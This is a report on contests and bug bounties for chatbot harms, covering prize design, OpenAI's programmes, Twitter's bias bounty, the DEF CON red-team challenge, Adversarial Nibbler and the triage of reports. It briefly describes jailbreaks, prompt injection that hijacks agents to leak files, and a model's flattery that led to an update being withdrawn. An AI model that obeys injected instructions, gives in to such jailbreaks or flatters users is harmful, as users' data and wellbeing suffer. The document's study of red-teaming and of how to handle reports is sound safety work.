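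Paying more for severe chatbot outputs can tempt people to stage harm. An entrant might spend forty messages coaxing the chatbot into encouraging self-harm, submit only the last three, and claim to have been a distressed user. OpenAI's flat prize reduced this temptation but did not remove it, because a shocking answer may still impress judges. If staging raises the chance of winning $500 in credits from 2% to 10%, it is worth $40 to an entrant who values the credits at face value.

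Staging is less of a problem in software security because a flaw is real however hard someone worked to find it. But whether a chatbot answer counts as harm in ordinary use depends on what the person was trying to do. OpenAI could void altered or fraudulent entries, but a staged conversation may be a genuine, unaltered record. An organiser can ask for the whole conversation, compare it with the company's logs, and have staff try plain versions of the question in new chats. Since chatbot answers vary, failing to reproduce the answer is a reason to lower the score for evidence but doesn't prove the entrant cheated.

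### What contest theory suggests

The best prize structure depends on whether the organiser wants one excellent entry or many good ones. In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) contrast researchers, who would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ideas, with sales managers, who want the highest total. A chatbot maker looking for one unknown, catastrophic failure is in the researchers' position, but one that wants to know the range of harms in ordinary use needs many decent reports.

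*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) calculates how to divide a fixed budget when the organiser also chooses how many people compete. Admitting two contestants and giving the winner the whole budget produces the greatest effort from any one person. Splitting the budget into equal prizes produces the greatest total effort, assuming that each extra unit of effort is as hard for a contestant as the last. OpenAI's twenty equal prizes fit the aim of getting many good reports, although the theorem does not show that twenty is the right number.

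Smaller rewards can also keep weaker contestants interested. In *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) compared a single prize with the same sum shared in proportion to each person's achievement. Sharing the prize attracted more entrants and raised total achievement, because differences in ability discouraged weaker contestants less. In interviews for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), three people who search for security flaws said they mainly looked at what a company paid for low- and medium-severity flaws, because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. A feedback contest could not easily copy the proportional design, because judges have no agreed unit for measuring the value of a report.

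#### Racing to be first

A bounty usually goes only to the first person who reports a flaw, as *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) explains. Several people may therefore work on the same flaw when only one of them will be paid. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that duplicates make up 30–40% of submissions. According to *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020), the rush to report first also leads to reports that lack essential details.

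In a contest with a deadline, entrants can take time to explain what happened and try the prompt again. This helps with chatbot harms, which often make no sense without context. But an entrant may hold back a dangerous example for weeks while improving the report. OpenAI's judging period did not begin until January, so an entry sent on the first day could have waited a month unless staff looked at it earlier.

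#### How many people to admit

More entrants make each person try less hard, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Terwiesch and Xu analyse contests for open-ended ideas in which entrants do not know exactly what the organiser will like. For a given prize, the effort of each entrant changes with the number of entrants, n, in this proportion:

effort per entrant ∝ (n − 1) ÷ n²

Going from 10 entrants to 100 cuts each person's effort to about a ninth. The organiser may still gain, because a hundred attempts are more varied than ten and the best may be better. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) found that in 9,661 software contests, extra competitors lowered the general standard but raised the chance of one exceptional solution. Overall, they helped when the best way to solve the problem was very uncertain. Finding unknown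 chatbot harms is highly uncertain, so an open contest is a sensible way to look for a few exceptional reports.

Even a huge crowd can miss a flaw. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a search for one hidden thing, such as a software flaw. People search only if searching costs them less than the prize multiplied by their chance of finding the flaw and winning. If several people find it, one of them, chosen at random, gets the prize.

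In one example, a contest offers a $500 prize, each searcher has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and searching takes at least $20 worth of time. In a very large crowd, people keep joining until a searcher's expected winnings fall to about $20. Under the model's equations, this happens when an average of about 22 people are searching. There is then an 11% chance that none of them finds the flaw, and inviting a million more people would not reduce it. In some cases, inviting more people lowers the chance of success, because potential searchers expect more competition and stay away.

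The limit disappears if some people don't find searching a burden, for example because they enjoy it. Gersbach and colleagues show that a large enough crowd is then almost certain to find the flaw. Many people test chatbots for fun, so a contest can benefit from making entry easy. But these people may not ask the questions that lead to harm in ordinary use.

#### Reducing the role of luck

Entrants also try less hard if winning depends mostly on the judges' taste. Terwiesch and Xu model this as random variation in how much the organiser likes an entry. OpenAI's novelty criterion added a good deal of luck, since a report's novelty depended partly on what the company already knew, and outsiders could not see all of that. An organiser can help by publishing a list of known problems and a few scored sample entries, but must leave out details that help people misuse the chatbot.

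### Whether such a contest is worth running

Although the prizes are cheap, judging the entries may be expensive. Suppose three judges each spend five minutes on every entry. A thousand entries would take 250 hours, which at $50 an hour costs $12,500, more than OpenAI's entire prize fund. Ten thousand entries would take the three judges about five months of full-time work. The organiser would need someone to sort the entries first, and a careless sorter could throw out the best ones.

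In return for prizes, the company gets written explanations that a thumbs-down does not provide. The company can also use the contest criteria to tell users what kind of harm it wants to hear about. Even people who never enter may read them and realise that a wrong answer about a medicine is worth reporting. It is unknown how many users OpenAI's announcement influenced in this way.

Entrants choose to take part, so their reports can't show how common a harm is or who suffers most from it. OpenAI also restricted entry to adults and excluded residents of Brazil, Italy, Vietnam, Quebec and several other places. Contest law may explain some of these exclusions, but they still kept out some people who had received harmful advice. A teenager given dangerous dieting advice could not enter, although a parent with a ChatGPT account could have described the advice.

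In-house judges know the system and can tell whether a fault is new to the company. They also have reasons to prefer faults that are easy to fix or not too embarrassing, although there is no evidence that OpenAI's judges did so. Honest judges can also disagree about who should win. After the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's essay contest, an organiser commented on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that other employees might have chosen different winners. Readers could at least examine the winning essays and disagree with the judges' choices.

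OpenAI did not have to publish its findings, though entrants gave it a permanent, royalty-free licence to use their reports. Anyone who wanted the winners' names had to ask by email within 60 days of the contest's close. If the contest closed at the entry deadline, the last day to ask was 1 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI was due to notify the last winners.

There appears to be no published list of winners or account of the results. The contest did not necessarily fail, since OpenAI may have used the entries internally. But outsiders cannot tell whether it uncovered an unknown harm, led to a fix or even awarded all twenty prizes. A developer can reasonably spend $10,000 on such an experiment, but users and other developers learn little from it unless the organiser publishes the findings.

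### Choices for a new organiser

A new organiser should first decide which harms it wants to hear about, because most other choices depend on that. The alternatives below are for an organiser that, like OpenAI, mainly wants reports of harm in non-adversarial use.

| Choice | OpenAI's rule | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Three with equal weight | Half the score for harm in ordinary use, and a separate prize for ideas about outreach |
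| Prize | API credits | Cash, or the winner's choice of credits or a subscription |
| Publicity | OpenAI may publish the winner's name and entry | The winner chooses whether to be anonymous |
| Number of entries | Unlimited, with one prize per person | Up to five, any of which can win |
| Evidence | A problematic answer from ChatGPT, in no set format | The full conversation and the results of repeat attempts |
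| Urgent reports | No separate procedure | Staff read entries on arrival and act before the judging |
| Judges | Three employees | Employees and outside experts, such as a pharmacist, who score separately |
| Results | Winners' names on request | A public summary of the harms found and the fixes made |

The organiser also needs a rule for duplicate reports, which OpenAI's contest rules did not mention. If ten people report the same bad advice about a medicine, that suggests the fault is common. The organiser could enter the best-documented report in the contest and give it extra points because nine other people reported the same fault. It would then have to check that the ten are unconnected, since the extra points would give entrants a reason to recruit friends to send in matching reports.

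The length of the contest affects which harms people can report. OpenAI's contest ended when ChatGPT was a month old, so nobody could have reported a dependence on it that took six months to develop. To find such harms, the organiser should wait until people have used the product for longer and invite reports about their whole experience across several conversations.

Terwiesch and Xu suggest running a contest in two rounds. Anyone could submit a short report in the first round, and the organiser would invite the most promising entrants to a smaller second round, where each would have a better chance of winning and more reason to investigate carefully. The organiser could pay all the finalists for their time, which would help people who cannot afford to work for only a chance of a prize.

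### Scoring two invented entries

In entry A, a woman asks whether her father can take ibuprofen for his knee while he is on warfarin, a blood thinner. The chatbot tells her it is fine, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. She sends the full conversation and reports that she got the same advice in three of five new chats. She adds a one-line suggestion that the company ask pharmacists what their customers have heard from chatbots.

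In entry B, a programmer spends forty messages teaching the chatbot an invented language and then gets it to write racist jokes in that language. The trick is new to the judges, and it works every time. He submits a transcript and a detailed plan for recruiting translators to report offensive answers in less common languages.

The table scores both entries out of ten, first with OpenAI's weights and then with weights that favour harm in ordinary use.

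| Criterion | OpenAI's weight | Alternative weight | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in non-adversarial use | One third | 50% | 9 | 2 |
| Novelty or better understanding | One third | 25% | 4 | 9 |
| Ideas for reaching more stakeholders | One third | None | 3 | 6 |
| Evidence that others can check | None | 25% | 8 | 9 |
| **Score with OpenAI's weights** | | | **5.3** | **5.7** |
| **Score with alternative weights** | | | **7.5** | **5.5** |

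With OpenAI's weights, the racist jokes rank above the dangerous medical advice, even though hardly anyone would encounter the jokes by accident. If the judges had given the programmer's plan five points instead of six, the entries would have tied and the tie-break would have put the woman's report first. With the alternative weights, her report leads by two points, so a small disagreement between judges would not change the order.

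Before announcing the rules, an organiser can test them by having the judges score invented entries separately and then compare their marks. If the marks differ widely on a criterion, the organiser should rewrite that criterion, because entrants will find it at least as hard to interpret as the judges did.

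## What later contests and bounties asked for, paid and found

In April 2023, just over three months after the ChatGPT contest closed, OpenAI launched a bounty that offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws, such as a way to take over someone else's account (OpenAI, 2023). Users could still report dangerous answers, but OpenAI did not pay for those reports. In 2025 the company ran a private contest that offered money for one narrow kind of safety problem, and in March 2026 it opened a public bounty for other kinds, though mostly not those that ordinary users encounter. By then other organisations had run contests and published some of what the entrants found.

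### Why OpenAI excluded model answers

OpenAI runs its bug bounty through Bugcrowd, a company that manages such programmes. OpenAI said on the bounty's page that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It would therefore pay nothing for offensive answers, harmful instructions or invented facts unless they also had a security effect that staff could verify. It directed people to report these problems through a feedback form instead. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted the same wording at the launch, and OpenAI was still using it in late 2025.

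Bounties may be harder to run for chatbot faults than for ordinary software bugs. A sponsor has to decide whether a report is valid, whether someone else sent it first, and when the problem is fixed. An engineer can usually do this for a broken login page. But if two people report wrong doses for different drugs, in different words, it may be unclear whether they have found one fault or two. Retraining may also make the error rarer without ending it, so it isn't obvious when to close the report.

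OpenAI later got round this difficulty for one narrow class of failure. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten set questions about biological and chemical dangers. Because the questions were fixed in advance, judges could tell whether an entry had succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a successor to this contest into a permanent private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The method suits dangers that experts can test with set questions, but it does not help with failures such as bad advice to a patient about a cough.

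### The Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not count as security flaws. Much of it concerns agents. An attacker may hijack a victim's agent by planting text in a web page or document, for example to make the agent send the attacker private files. OpenAI accepts reports of such attacks if they work at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of agents that carry out forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, or that do something else likely to cause material harm. Leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans also qualify.

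To earn the top reward of $7,500, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps for dealing with it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI decides the amount. OpenAI says it requires a remedy because it wants to pay for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

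OpenAI does not pay for general ways around its content policy that cause no demonstrable harm, such as those that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It may pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm if the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that reflects the 2023 objection.

The woman in the invented contest entry got dangerous advice about ibuprofen and warfarin in three of five new chats. No attacker was involved, and she can't say which change to the model would correct the advice, so her report could qualify only case by case, and OpenAI could reasonably send her to the feedback form instead. The programmer who got racist jokes in an invented language would probably earn nothing either.

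The 50% condition makes sense for hijacked agents because an attacker wants a reliable method. It would be a poor test for accidental harm, where a rare failure can affect more people than a reliable attack. If 100,000 people ask a medical question and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, 2,000 people get that answer. If a hijacking method works 60% of the time and is used on 50 people, it affects 30.

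A sponsor that sets such a threshold should also say how many attempts it expects. Three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 95%, while 60 in 100 narrow the range to roughly 50% to 70%.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI had paid rewards for 409 security flaws between April 2023 and the launch of the Safety Bug Bounty. No comparable figure for the safety programme, or list of problems found or fixed, appears to have been published by December 2026.

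Outsiders are unlikely to learn much from the researchers themselves. SecurityWeek reports that the safety programme follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions. Those rules require researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorises disclosure, which it aims to do within 90 days. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, told TechTarget in 2023 that the secrecy then in force was "shortsighted" and argued that the public should know about issues OpenAI chose not to fix.

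OpenAI has meanwhile greatly increased its security bounty. On 2 November 2026, it announced rewards of up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The article mentions no increase for the Safety Bug Bounty. If that program's limit is still $7,500, the maximum security reward is about 23 times the maximum safety reward.

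The gap is smaller for typical finds, since $172,000 illustrates an exceptional case and is not a sum OpenAI has paid. In another of the company's examples, reported in Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. A researcher who can do either kind of work now has a strong financial reason to look for security flaws.

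OpenAI also pays a 15% bonus for a reliable demonstration, which sponsors have good reason to want. In January 2026, the open-source project curl ended its bounty after receiving a growing number of unreliable reports, some written with AI. Such reports could be a bigger problem for a bounty on harmful answers, because staff have to check the log before dismissing an invented conversation.

### Twitter's contest for bias

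Twitter was more open about its system and the results. Its software chose which part of a photo to show in a preview. In 2020 a user showed that the software kept cropping Barack Obama out of a picture with a white politician. Twitter's own tests confirmed that the software did not treat people equally, and the company began to phase it out in May 2021. That summer, Twitter (2021) released the model and its code to the public and offered prizes for finding further harms. The contest ran for one week and was open to anyone with an account on HackerOne, another bounty platform.

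Entrants had to describe the harm, explain why it mattered, grade their own work and supply code so that the judges could repeat the test. Four judges scored the entries, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). Harm from ordinary photos earned more points than harm that required a doctored photo, and stereotyping earned more than damage to someone's reputation or finances. The judges then adjusted the score for severity, likelihood, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence.

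Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, said writing this scoring guide was the hardest part, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Researchers had classified many kinds of harm, but she found very little work that put a value on each.

More than 30 individuals and teams entered the contest. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning findings. The first-prize winner altered faces and showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Several entrants reported similar harms, which gave Twitter some confirmation that the harms were real.

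Twitter paid five winners a total of $7,000 for this, and about 25 other entrants got nothing. Kayser-Bril estimated in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the $7,000 was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, although a member of Twitter's ethics team had said that finding all these biases would have taken the team a year.

Twitter also took little risk, because users and its own researchers had already exposed the software's faults and the company was already abandoning it. The contest therefore did not cause the main fix, but Twitter said it would use the scoring guide to assess its other models.

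#### The people the scoring left out

Kenway and colleagues at the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that studies harm from AI, sharply criticised Twitter's contest. Their 2022 report on bounties for algorithmic harms draws on interviews with people who run security bounties and includes a case study of the contest. According to Kucenko and colleagues, Kenway's team objected that Twitter had neither rewarded nor recognised the people who first raised the problem. Twitter also did not publish the winners' scores, so nobody else could learn how the judges had applied the guide.

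Kenway and colleagues also warned that extra points for the number of people affected discourage entrants from looking for harm to small groups, such as trans people. For example, if judges rate severity and the number of people affected from one to three and multiply the two, a severe harm to a small group scores three, while a moderate harm to a large group scores six. An organiser could instead rate the share of a group that suffers the harm, or set aside a prize for harms to small groups.

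### The DEF CON challenge

Twitter's entrants chose what to look for, but at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, organisers gave visitors 21 tasks that involved making language models fail in specific ways. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides with initial data, lists tasks such as getting a model to invent a law, recommend a bad password practice or reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part.

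Participants submitted a conversation for grading when they believed they had succeeded. For several misinformation tasks, graders had to be able to check the facts on Wikipedia. This made grading quick, but it ruled out many errors that hurt people, such as wrong advice about how much notice a landlord must give in a particular city.

The graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, which would match if the graders had reviewed only about 5,950 submissions. The top three participants had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%, and each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

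The acceptance rate measures how well participants judged their own success. It doesn't measure how often the models failed, because people could abandon unsuccessful conversations without submitting them. About 15% of all 17,469 conversations ended in an accepted submission, but this isn't the failure rate in ordinary use either, because participants were trying to make the models fail.

The number of conversations about a task is also a poor measure of how dangerous the problem is. Participants held 2,350 conversations about the hidden card number but only 435 about legal misinformation and 275 about false information on citizens' rights. Finding a hidden number is a good puzzle, and participants know at once when they have solved it, while those looking for a false statement about voting have to check the facts. An organiser that cares more about voting could assign tasks to participants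 or give more points for the neglected ones.

### Harmless prompts and unsafe pictures

The Adversarial Nibbler contest came closer to ordinary use because its organisers asked for prompts that looked harmless but made image generators produce unsafe pictures, such as a realistic gun in response to a request for a toy. *DataPerf* (2022), which describes the project that included the contest, says the contest focused on these cases because they are the hardest for a filter that reads only the prompt, and because they could harm "non-adversarial end users". The proposal, *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), adds that companies usually give this kind of testing to a limited number of crowdworkers or experts, and that a wider public might find a wider range of harms.

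*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first round of a contest, held from July to October 2023. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from five models, without knowing which model had made each one. After choosing an unsafe picture, they explained what was wrong with it and which group of people it targeted, if any. The organisers paid no prize money but offered places on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at an academic workshop.

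Those rewards mainly attract academics, the group the organisers targeted with their publicity. Of 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted something. Website statistics suggest that more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa.

#### Who checked the pictures

Fourteen professionals trained in safety work checked the entries, with five checking each one. One in ten of the items they saw had a known answer, and on these their average accuracy was 92% for pictures and 82% for prompts. Quaye and colleagues found judgements about the prompts more subjective. They also acknowledge that the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. If a participant submits a picture with a stereotype that mainly members of one community recognise, five raters from outside that community may vote against it. Since participants named the group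 a picture targeted, an organiser could bring in a rater from that group before rejecting the entry.

The first round produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures, about 1,500 of them with detailed human annotations. The organisers released a public set of annotated prompts so that other developers could test their models. Unusually, they also saved every attempt, including those that participants did not submit, so researchers can see how much searching it took to find a striking example.

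Some harmless-looking prompts are written with harmful intent. *DataPerf* lists both benign prompts that produce an unsafe picture nobody expected and subversive prompts whose authors expected it. Only the benign ones represent accidents in ordinary use. An organiser could separate the two kinds by showing each prompt, without the picture, to non-participants and asking what they would expect to see.

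### What the prizes bought

The table compares the three contests. Twitter offered more money per entry than DEF CON but required much more work. Its entrants had to submit code and a written argument, while DEF CON participants only had to submit a conversation.

| | Twitter | DEF CON | Adversarial Nibbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Convention visitors, including 220 students flown in for it | The public, mainly academics |
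| Prizes | $7,000 in cash | Three graphics cards worth $13,500 in total | Leaderboard places and a chance to publish |
| Entries | Over 30 | 6,384 | About 1,500 with human annotations |
| Prize value per entry | At most about $230 | About $2 | None |
| Checking | Four judges, who could rerun the code | Graders, often using Wikipedia | Five trained raters per entry |
| Results released | Winning findings, without scores | Initial totals and counts by task | Annotated prompts and a tool for exploring them |

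Money was evidently not the main attraction for most participants, but a company could still lose people by offering too little. A pharmacist who spends a week testing medical advice is doing skilled work and may expect more pay than someone who spends an evening solving a puzzle at a convention.

### What other developers pay for

Few companies followed Twitter. The research firm Forrester forecast that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022, according to Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* When Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they found five organisations that had offered them: Twitter, the US Department of Defense, the nonprofits Bias Buccaneers and Humane Intelligence, and Bugcrowd, which offers private contests to its customers. The publicly announced prize funds ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. The largest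 came from the Department of Defense, which invited people in the United States to look for bias in an open-source language model.

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were not among the five. The survey covered only bounties for bias, so a company could pay for reports of other harmful outputs without appearing in it. The Algorithmic Justice League says Google has run a programme for reports of data abuse.

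The large sums go to finding security flaws. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid $17 million in bug bounties in 2025, and ITPro reports that Microsoft has extended its bounty to all its products and to other companies' code. That extension does not in itself make a harmful chatbot answer eligible for payment.

Kayser-Bril attributes the difference to incentives. Companies may have to disclose data breaches, and customers may choose a product because it is secure. People who suffer from a biased algorithm are often not its customers, and regulators have had little capacity to detect the bias. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because the person who gets dangerous advice may well be a paying customer. But they may never find out that the advice was wrong, and so have no reason to cancel.

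Companies also have to spend money on handling the reports they receive. Kenway and colleagues warn that a company needs "digestive systems" to prioritise reports, assess them and act on them. According to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022), they also call for fair pay, some form of public disclosure, and participants from outside computer science. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has a triage team, but its confidentiality rules fit poorly with public disclosure, and its demand for technical remedies makes it harder for people outside computer science to take part. A social worker, for example, may immediately recognise harmful advice to an abused teenager without knowing how to retrain a model.

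### Whether a bounty can reward a pattern

Chowdhury told Platformer in *How Twitter got research right* that a problem can be spread so thinly across a population that individual users may not feel its effects. No single report would show such a problem, so bounties, which usually pay for one flaw at a time, are an awkward way to find it.

Twitter's contest shows that a contest can uncover bias when one person can run the system many times. In *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, an entrant tested the cropping software on photographs of rooms and objects from households with known incomes. The entrant found that the software favoured cheap rooms and expensive objects, a pattern nobody could have seen in one photo.

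A similar test would work on a chatbot. Suppose an entrant asks for 400 reference letters for people with identical records, half with women's names and half with men's, and the chatbot praises warmth instead of skill in 30% of the women's letters and 18% of the men's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 200 tests. With ten letters for each sex, the chatbot might praise warmth in three of the women's letters and two of the men's, which would be too few to support a conclusion.

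Payment creates a further problem because entrants can keep testing until they find something. Someone who compares 20 traits that do not differ has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. The sponsor should therefore repeat the test on new letters before paying. A false finding has only a 5% chance of passing the second test, while a real gap of 12 points will usually reappear if the sample is large enough.

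The sponsor would also have to stop requiring a discrete fix. Twitter concluded that the biases seemed to lie in the core of its model and often came from the training data, so no entrant could have fixed them with a few lines of code. A careful measurement is worth paying for even if the company needs a year to fix the problem.

Entrants without technical skills can contribute to such measurements. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) notes that bias bounties rely heavily on technical experts, but that Twitter's entrants built on what everyday users had noticed. A sponsor could split the reward between the person who spots a possible pattern and the person who measures it. This would have addressed the complaint that Twitter gave nothing to the users who first noticed the cropping.

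The method fails if the pattern appears only across different people's lives. For example, a chatbot might lead some lonely users to see less of their friends over six months, even if each conversation is kind and sensible. A user can describe what happened but cannot show that the chatbot caused it or that it happens to others, and an outside tester cannot reproduce six months of someone's life.

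The usual rule of paying only the first person to report a problem makes this worse, because it may take many similar accounts to turn a suspicion into evidence. Paying for every account would encourage people to invent them. Staff could check that the conversations took place, but not whether the user had stopped seeing friends.

A company could instead pay for predictions that it can test against its own records. An outsider might predict that people who talk to the chatbot for more than two hours a day will mention their friends less often after three months, and would be paid if the records confirmed it. But the company would control the evidence and might prefer to find nothing, so an independent reviewer should have access to the records, under strict privacy rules, and decide whether the prediction was right.

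For most such harms, a contract would be better than a bounty. Kenway and colleagues include contracts among the ways to pay outside researchers, who are then paid whatever they find. For example, a charity for lonely people could interview its members several times over a year, with their consent, and compare those who use the chatbot heavily with those who don't. The company would pay the charity and the members for their time. Nobody would earn more by describing worse harm, and the charity could report finding no harm without losing money.

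## Turning many reports into a finding

Feedback buttons, appeals, contests and bounties all produce reports, and someone has to decide whether anything is wrong with the chatbot. One user's bad experience may be a fluke, a misunderstanding or the first sign of a fault that affects thousands of people. Triage can settle some cases from a single report. For the rest, the company has to combine reports and compare them with how people use the product.

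### From a batch of reports to a decision

Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot and, in the following week, receives 240 reports of wrong advice about medicines. When each report arrives, staff check it for signs that someone is in danger. The rest of the work has seven steps.

1. Remove duplicates. Some users press the button twice, and a conversation that spreads on social media brings in reports from people who only read about it. Matching reports to conversations leaves 190. Two users who independently got the same bad advice are not duplicates, so staff count both.
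2. Reproduce the output. Staff repeat the question about 20 times on the version the user had, with the same earlier messages and settings. If the bad advice comes back three times, engineers can test a fix against it. Twenty harmless answers in a row don't clear the chatbot, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.
3. Grade severity. Staff consider the worst injury the answer could plausibly cause, how likely a user is to act on it, and whether anyone could undo the damage. A polite note about a tenfold overdose outranks a furious one about a misspelled brand name.
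4. Group similar reports by the fault they describe, whatever category the user ticked. Of the 190 reports, 70 may concern medicines that people take on a schedule, although users filed them under "Inaccurate", "Harmful" and "Other".
5. Compare each group with how people use the product. Seventy reports are far more worrying if 10,000 conversations that week were about medicine schedules than if two million were. Staff also check how many such reports the old version received.
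6. Decide what to do and record the reason. The company can restore the old version, restrict some answers, retrain the model, investigate further or leave things alone. If it does nothing, it sets a date or a number of further reports that will reopen the question.
7. Tell the people who reported the problem what happened. If the advice was dangerous, the company should also use its logs to warn users who received it and never complained.

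Removing duplicates can greatly reduce the number of apparent incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 incidents involving self-driving cars that had produced 565 media reports. Counting each report as a separate incident would have given more than seven times the actual number.

Companies may be most tempted to skip grouping the reports, because they can answer every report without it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes people's complaints to their banks, which have to respond. Academics who analysed those complaints together found worrying trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no further enforcement or legislation that came from such analysis. A chatbot company could likewise answer each report without acting on the wider pattern if it judges its triage team by how many reports the team closes.

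### When one report is enough

Vaccine regulators handle severe events differently from routine ones. In the United States, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Reporting is voluntary for patients, but manufacturers and health professionals must report some events. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs VAERS with the Food and Drug Administration. For covid vaccines, it planned to produce routine tables of reports by age, vaccine and type of event, and to add a clinical review for reports of listed events such as death, stroke and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction (CDC, 2022). A review can begin before anyone knows whether the vaccine caused the event.

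A chatbot company can draw up a similar list. One report justifies immediate action if the possible harm is severe and staff can confirm the fault without knowing how common it is. Staff need a pattern of reports when an answer would be acceptable on its own, or when the user can't tell whether the chatbot caused the harm.

| Invented report | Is one report enough? | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
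| The chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm | Yes | Reviews the conversation the same day and offers the user help |
| An answer contained another customer's address | Yes, once the log confirms it | Switches off the feature and looks for other leaks |
| The chatbot gave a toddler's dose wrongly in 3 of 20 repeats | Yes | Restricts answers about that medicine and tests similar ones |
| A reference letter praised a woman's warmth and not her skill | No | Generates and compares many letters |
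| A user sees less of friends after six months with the chatbot | No | Offers support, collects similar accounts and plans a study |
| Answers seem more flattering since an update | No | Compares reports and answers from before and after the update |

The first action should usually be narrow and easy to reverse. Blocking answers about one medicine for two days inconveniences some users, but the company can lift the block if the report proves wrong. Retraining the whole model because of one report is riskier, since it could make the chatbot refuse harmless questions about other medicines.

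### Aggregated individual reporting

Users may themselves need to hear about other people's experiences before they can judge their own. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which people who examined algorithms were unsure whether some behaviour was harmful, partly because they did not know how others had experienced it. In their position paper, revised in June 2026, they propose aggregated individual reporting as a way to connect such experiences. Their definition has three parts:

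- People affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it.
- An administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate how the system behaves.
- Certain results of the evaluation lead the administrator to act.

This definition excludes many existing ways of collecting reports. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain news stories about many different systems, so they provide little information about how any one system behaves. Bug bounties usually deal with reports one at a time. The definition also excludes a company that publishes a chart of complaints but never acts on it. It does include reports from affected people who aren't users, such as the relatives of someone who uses ChatGPT.

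The third part works best if the administrator decides in advance which results will lead to which action. For example, a developer might commit to restoring the previous version if reports of dangerous flattery become widespread after an update. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 after complaints about flattery spread on social media, but that depended on the problem being easy to post about. Complaints about a fault that affects a few hundred people with a rare illness are unlikely to spread as widely.

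Who runs the programme affects what the reports can achieve. A developer knows how people use the product and can change it, but can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A hospital that buys an AI tool for writing up appointments can't retrain it, but can warn its doctors and press the supplier for a fix. In one such project, clinicians' comments pointed to types of error that might affect patient safety. An independent organisation can use publicity or the courts, but usually has less information and may run out of money.

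Independent projects have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, the nonprofit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. FairFare, which collects data on the pay of ride-hailing drivers, helped drivers organise and directly influenced legislation.

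Dai and colleagues write that, as far as they know, public systems of this kind for AI are "not currently in mainstream use". Developers may do something similar internally, but outsiders can't check how they combine the reports or what results would make them act.

### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of use

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a test for whether a group experiences harm more often than average. The test checks whether the group is overrepresented by a factor of at least β, meaning that its share of reports is at least β times its share of the population that could have reported.

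Suppose that conversations about mental health make up 8% of a chatbot's use and 16% of the reports of harmful answers. Here β is 2. Users in these conversations may be more likely to report harmful answers, so this doesn't show that such answers are twice as common there as on average.

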